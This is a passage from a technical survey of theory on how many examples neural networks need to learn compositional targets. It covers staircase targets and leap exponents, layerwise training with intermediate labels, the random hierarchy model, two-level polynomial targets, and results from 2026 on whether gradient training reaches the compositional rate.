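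Actual training needs far less data. Zhang and colleagues used Adam to train a network with four quadratic neurons on a multiple of x₁² + ½x₂², and measured the smallest exponent α for which d^α examples were enough. This exponent fell towards one as d increased. In concurrent work, Montanari and Wang analysed standard gradient descent with n proportional to d. They found the exact threshold at which gradient descent begins to detect some of the hidden directions, but did not establish whether it finds them all.

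If an efficient algorithm can find the subspace, then projecting fresh data onto the estimated subspace and fitting local polynomials should again reach the minimax exponent for link functions of general smoothness. It is unknown whether gradient training of a network also reaches this exponent.

### Staircases and leaps

Some targets reveal their hidden directions only one after another. Take independent inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the target is x₁x₂x₃, the response is uncorrelated with every single input and with every product of two inputs, so a method based on correlations must find all three at once. Adding two lower steps makes the problem much easier:

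f₀(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The response now correlates with x₁. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the network can use products with it, and

x₁ · f₀(x) = 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃

correlates with x₂. In the same way, x₁x₂ · f₀(x) = 1 + x₂ + x₃ reveals x₃. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz called such targets staircases and showed in 2022 and 2023 that the size of the largest step governs how many examples training needs. This size, the leap, is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the product alone. For normal inputs, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* describes it as the largest jump in Hermite degree, given the directions already learned. With one hidden direction, it is the information exponent.

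Zhang and colleagues cite a guarantee for networks that requires on the order of d^leap examples, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 1,000 examples for the staircase (leap 1) and a billion for the product (leap 3). If d is fixed, the leap changes only the constants.

The power-iteration theorem does not cover all staircases, because the first stage uses the matrix M before the network has learned anything. In the target He₂(x₁) + He₂(x₁)·He₂(x₂), for instance, the direction x₂ appears only in a product with a function of x₁, so under squared error M contains x₁ but not x₂. Squaring the responses would reveal x₂. For other targets, no transformation reveals every direction at once, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their result extends to these targets.

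A network can learn the later directions of a staircase target if training continues after it finds the first ones. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Yatin Dandi and colleagues, in which successive gradient steps uncover these additional directions, each step using a fresh batch of order d examples.

### Labels for every level

In a deeper composition, the hidden quantities are nonlinear functions of the input, so finding the right directions in the first layer is not enough. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that layer-by-layer training can learn hierarchies of any depth in polynomial time if every training example also includes labels for the intermediate levels.

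Each example has J labels, each either +1 or −1. For an image, a low-level label might indicate a curved line and a higher-level one a leaf. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and labels at every later level are simple functions of lower-level labels. A function is simple if it is the sign of a polynomial of fixed degree K with bounded coefficients, which includes any function of K lower-level labels. The algorithm is not given the level of each label.

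The network is residual, with blocks of the form

z → z + W₂ σ(W₁z + v).

The weights W₁ and v are random and stay fixed. W₂ starts at zero, so an untrained block passes its input on unchanged. Training goes through the blocks in order, changing only W₂ and using all J labels as targets for each block. Training a block is therefore a convex problem of fitting a linear predictor on random features of the previous block's predictions.

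The proof climbs the hierarchy one level at a time:

1. Linear combinations of enough random neurons can approximate any polynomial of degree K, so the first trained block predicts all first-level labels correctly.
2. Second-level labels are simple functions of the signs of these predictions. But the block passes on numbers such as 0.1 or 0.7, and a polynomial that has the right sign at +1 and −1 may have the wrong sign there.
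3. The next blocks continue to train the first-level labels. Each block reduces their loss by a constant factor, until the predictions are close to +1 or −1.
4. The second-level labels are now simple functions of the predictions themselves, so the next block learns them, and the argument repeats for the third level.

The probability of getting any label wrong falls like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The computation is polynomial, but the sizes are again impractical. If every label depends on two labels of the level below, the theorem uses about 2,200 blocks per level at a million examples. If we also assume 100 labels, three levels and hidden constants equal to one, its error bound falls below one only at about 10^38 examples.

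The intermediate labels are essential because a deep enough hierarchy can compute a cryptographic function, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn such a function from its final label alone. With labels at every level, each step is a separate, easy learning problem. Daniely shows that for every circuit of polynomial size there is a hierarchy from which this training learns the circuit. Earlier results covered only circuits of logarithmic depth.

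The supervisor does not have to label every part of the circuit. In a second theorem, each extra label is a majority vote over k randomly chosen gates from one level. If each level has d gates, somewhat more than k² · d · log(number of possible inputs) of these labels per level are enough to produce a learnable hierarchy. For k = 3, d = 100 and all 2^100 binary inputs, this formula gives about 62,000 labels per level.

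Similar information would remove most of the difficulty of the regression problem. If every example contained the exact values of all the intermediate functions, one could fit each piece separately with local polynomials in its few variables. Composing the fits should then give the compositional rate, up to logarithms, without a neural network. Daniely's theorem is a valuable result about training, but it assumes access to information whose absence makes compositions hard to learn.

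### The random hierarchy model

If training uses only the final label, the label must carry some information about the lower levels. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced a model with this property, the random hierarchy model, in 2024. Each example starts as a single symbol, which is its label. A random rule replaces the symbol with a group of s symbols from the next level, further random rules replace each of these, and so on for L rounds. The learner sees the final string of s^L tokens and the label. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) illustrates this with a small grammar in which α can become aab or aba, and a can become 000 or 101.

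Each symbol has c possible expansions, and no two symbols share one, so the string determines the label. Expansions of the same symbol, such as 000 and 101, are synonyms, meaning that exchanging them never changes the label. A learner can therefore recognise synonyms by comparing how often each label occurs with each group of symbols. Groups that are not synonyms have different label frequencies, but each random choice of expansion on the path from the label to the group reduces the difference. At the bottom level the difference is only of order c^(−L/2), so detecting it takes about c^L examples.

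Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need about this many, whereas shallow ones need about c^(s^L). For s = 2, c = 4 and L = 4, the strings have 16 tokens, and a deep network would need about 256 while a shallow one would need about 4 billion.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the positive half of this conjecture, up to factors of lower order. They train a convolutional network from the bottom level upwards. Each layer learns to predict the final label from the first group of its level alone, using squared error with a penalty on the weights. Its output approximates the list of label probabilities given that group, which is the same for synonyms. A fixed layer of random features maps different lists to nearly perpendicular vectors, which the next layer receives as codes for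 the symbols of its own level. They show that the errors stay under control from layer to layer.

The width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial in c^L and the other parameters. But the network's layout follows the known tree, so training only has to learn the rules, not which tokens belong together. The theorem also assumes that the label frequencies of different symbols are far enough apart. Ren and colleagues verified this for random rules when c, s and the number of symbols per level all grow like the logarithm of the string length. The much larger number for shallow networks is still supported only by heuristic arguments and experiments.

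A learner can do better by ignoring the label at first. Korchinski and colleagues studied methods that predict a hidden symbol from neighbouring hidden symbols at the same level. The number of random choices between a symbol and its neighbours is the same at every level, so the signal does not weaken at higher levels. They proved that, under regularity assumptions on the grammar, a clustering algorithm can recover every level below the label from about v·c³ examples, where v is the number of symbols per level. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number does not depend on L. With v = 10, c = 4 and L = 10, v·c³ is 640, while c^L is about a million. In their experiments, a network trained by gradient descent to predict its own hidden symbols needed a number of examples that grew like c^2.9, close to the predicted c³.

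This shortcut works because the grammar affects the inputs as well as the labels. In the compositional class, the input distribution need not depend on the structure of f₀. If the inputs are uniform on a cube, even unlimited unlabelled data contain no information about how f₀ is composed.

### Two-level polynomial targets

*Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) uses unstructured normal inputs and puts the hierarchy in the target instead. The first level consists of d^ε random polynomials of degree k in the inputs, where ε is a small positive number. The second level is a quadratic function of these polynomials, and a function of one variable applied to this quadratic function gives the response.

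If k = 2 and the last function is the identity, the target is a polynomial of degree four, and kernel methods need about d⁴ examples. The target is built from d^ε polynomials with about d² unknown coefficients each, or about d^(2+ε) in total, which suggests that far fewer examples are enough. For d = 100 and ε = 1/2, this count is about 100,000, compared with 100 million examples for kernel methods.

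Tabanelli and colleagues propose a method that should reach the smaller number. It builds a matrix like M, but uses all products of k inputs instead of the inputs themselves. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix estimate the first-level polynomials. A second matrix, built from these estimates, gives the quadratic function, and kernel regression fits the last step. In simulations with ε = 1/2 and between 80 and 140 inputs, the error dropped near the predicted d^2.5 examples.

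The proof is incomplete because it controls the first matrix only along the true polynomials, for ε below 1/3, and it is still a conjecture that the matrix's leading eigenvectors recover those polynomials. The method also computes eigenvectors explicitly instead of using gradient descent. In a related setting, Hengyu Fu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a three-layer network can learn with order d⁴ + d^(εp) examples, where p is the degree of the last function. Kernel methods need d^(4p) examples.

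Even less is known about greater depth. In 2025, Dandi and colleagues proposed, for every fixed depth, a class of targets that should require a deeper network. Tabanelli and colleagues say this paper shows that deep networks trained by gradient descent can learn from drastically fewer examples than shallow ones. Ren and colleagues, who include two of the Dandi paper's authors, say more cautiously that for this class it gives only a partial, conditional guarantee of weak recovery, meaning a better-than-random estimate of the hidden features.

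### When the lower levels are visible

These results share a requirement that Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, turned into a general principle. They study a simplified limit of training in which the layers learn one after another from very small weights. Each layer then selects the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

average of Yᵢ · zᵢzᵢᵀ,

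where zᵢ is the output of the previous layer for the i-th example. A nonlinear step produces new features, and the next layer repeats the search among them. Depth helps if every stage of the target has a noticeable correlation of low degree with the response, given the features found so far. On a two-class version of the image collection CIFAR-10, this procedure predicted better than layerwise gradient descent when data and training time were limited. It is a model of early training, not a theorem about standard gradient descent.

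Applied to the compositional class, the principle separates easier targets from harder ones. Take again

f₀(x) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)),

where all the pieces have smoothness 2. A search over sets of four inputs gives only n^(−1/2), not the minimax rate n^(−2/3). Suppose that the inputs are independent. The average response for given x₁ and x₂ is then a function of h₁ alone. If this function is strictly increasing, with a slope that stays above a positive constant, the average response contains the same information as h₁.

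It also depends on only two variables, so local polynomials estimate it at the rate n^(−2/3). One can do the same for x₃ and x₄, then use fresh data to regress Y on the two estimates, which is another two-variable problem. This layer-by-layer method should reach n^(−2/3) in polynomial time, even if it has to search for the right pairs of inputs.

The argument fails if the average response doesn't reveal the lower-level functions. For example, suppose g multiplies its two arguments, and h₁ and h₂ each average to zero. Then the average response given x₁ and x₂ is zero everywhere, whatever h₁ is. Other statistics, such as the average squared response, still depend on h₁ for this target, but nobody has shown that an efficient method works for every function in the class.

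Ganguli and Constantinescu's sawtooth is an extreme case. The sawtooth of depth L is made up of waves whose frequencies are odd multiples of 2^(L−1). No shallower sawtooth contains any of these frequencies, so the intermediate functions are uncorrelated with the target. Their squares correlate with it, but this correlation shrinks by a factor of four with each additional level of distance from the target. The lowest level, which a layer-by-layer method must learn first, therefore has the weakest signal. Ganguli and Constantinescu treat the resulting failure of gradient descent as an optimisation problem separate from their statistical theory.

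Visibility is not sufficient either. Ren and colleagues add that a lower layer must not absorb parts of the target that belong to higher levels, and that the next layer must be able to use its features. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied deep quadratic targets for which layer-by-layer training fails because the early layers learn slightly wrong features. Their network corrects these errors while the later layers train, but the proof relies on a highly specialised algorithm.

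### The compositional rate in late 2026

For gradient training to have the compositional rate, a theorem would have to allow smooth pieces of any shape and noisy responses, use only the final response, and give the minimax exponent of n. The results on hierarchical targets fall short in different ways:

| Result | Pieces | Noise in the responses | Final response only | Guaranteed error at fixed d |
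|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear, then a polynomial | No | Yes | n^(−1/2) |
| Daniely | Functions of binary labels | No | No | 1/n, for classification |
| Ren and colleagues | Discrete rules | No | Yes | No rate in n |
| Tabanelli and colleagues | Polynomials, then a function of one variable | No | Yes | No rate in n |

Tabanelli and colleagues also do not analyse gradient training, and one step of their argument is a conjecture.

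Huang and colleagues derived compositional bounds for the exact minimiser. Their bounds allow more weights than examples because they limit the product of the sizes of the weight matrices instead of the number of weights. For the composition of two-variable functions above, their formula gives a rate of n^(−1/10), compared with the minimax rate of n^(−2/3). At a million examples, ignoring constants, these are about 0.25 and 0.0001. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their bounds are sharp.

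No known theorem in this literature shows that gradient training reaches the compositional rate. In June 2026, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* pointed out that approximation theory establishes that compositional minimisers exist, but not whether stochastic gradient descent reaches them. In August, Kohler and colleagues still described the compositional rates as results for least squares, and the gradient-descent results as results for functions assumed only to be smooth. In October, Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) wrote in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* that theory does not establish the benefit of compositional structure for practical gradient-based training. There may be a very recent proof, possibly found by AI, that specialists have not yet taken up.

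Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann also measured how much of the benefit gradient-based training obtains in practice. Their main targets are functions of eight inputs built by chaining smooth functions of two variables, and the responses contain a little noise. They used Adam to train ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 32 neurons on 512 to 32,768 examples. For comparison, they trained the same networks after deleting every connection that the target's structure does not need. The networks with deleted connections learned from substantially fewer examples than the fully connected networks and networks trained with several methods that look for sparse connections during training.

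Since both kinds of network were trained with the same optimiser, much of the difficulty seems to be in finding out which quantities belong together. This fits Schmidt-Hieber's suggestion to fix a good pattern of connections in advance, but choosing such a pattern requires knowledge of the target.

Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann then had the network learn its connections differently. Each neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space, only nearby neurons connect, and gradient descent moves the positions along with the weights. Compared with fully connected networks, this reduced the area under the learning curve, a measure of average error over the range of sample sizes, by 20% for a four-level tree and by 27% across 32 randomly generated structures. Fully connected networks did better on targets with a single function of many variables. The experiments do not determine an exponent of n.
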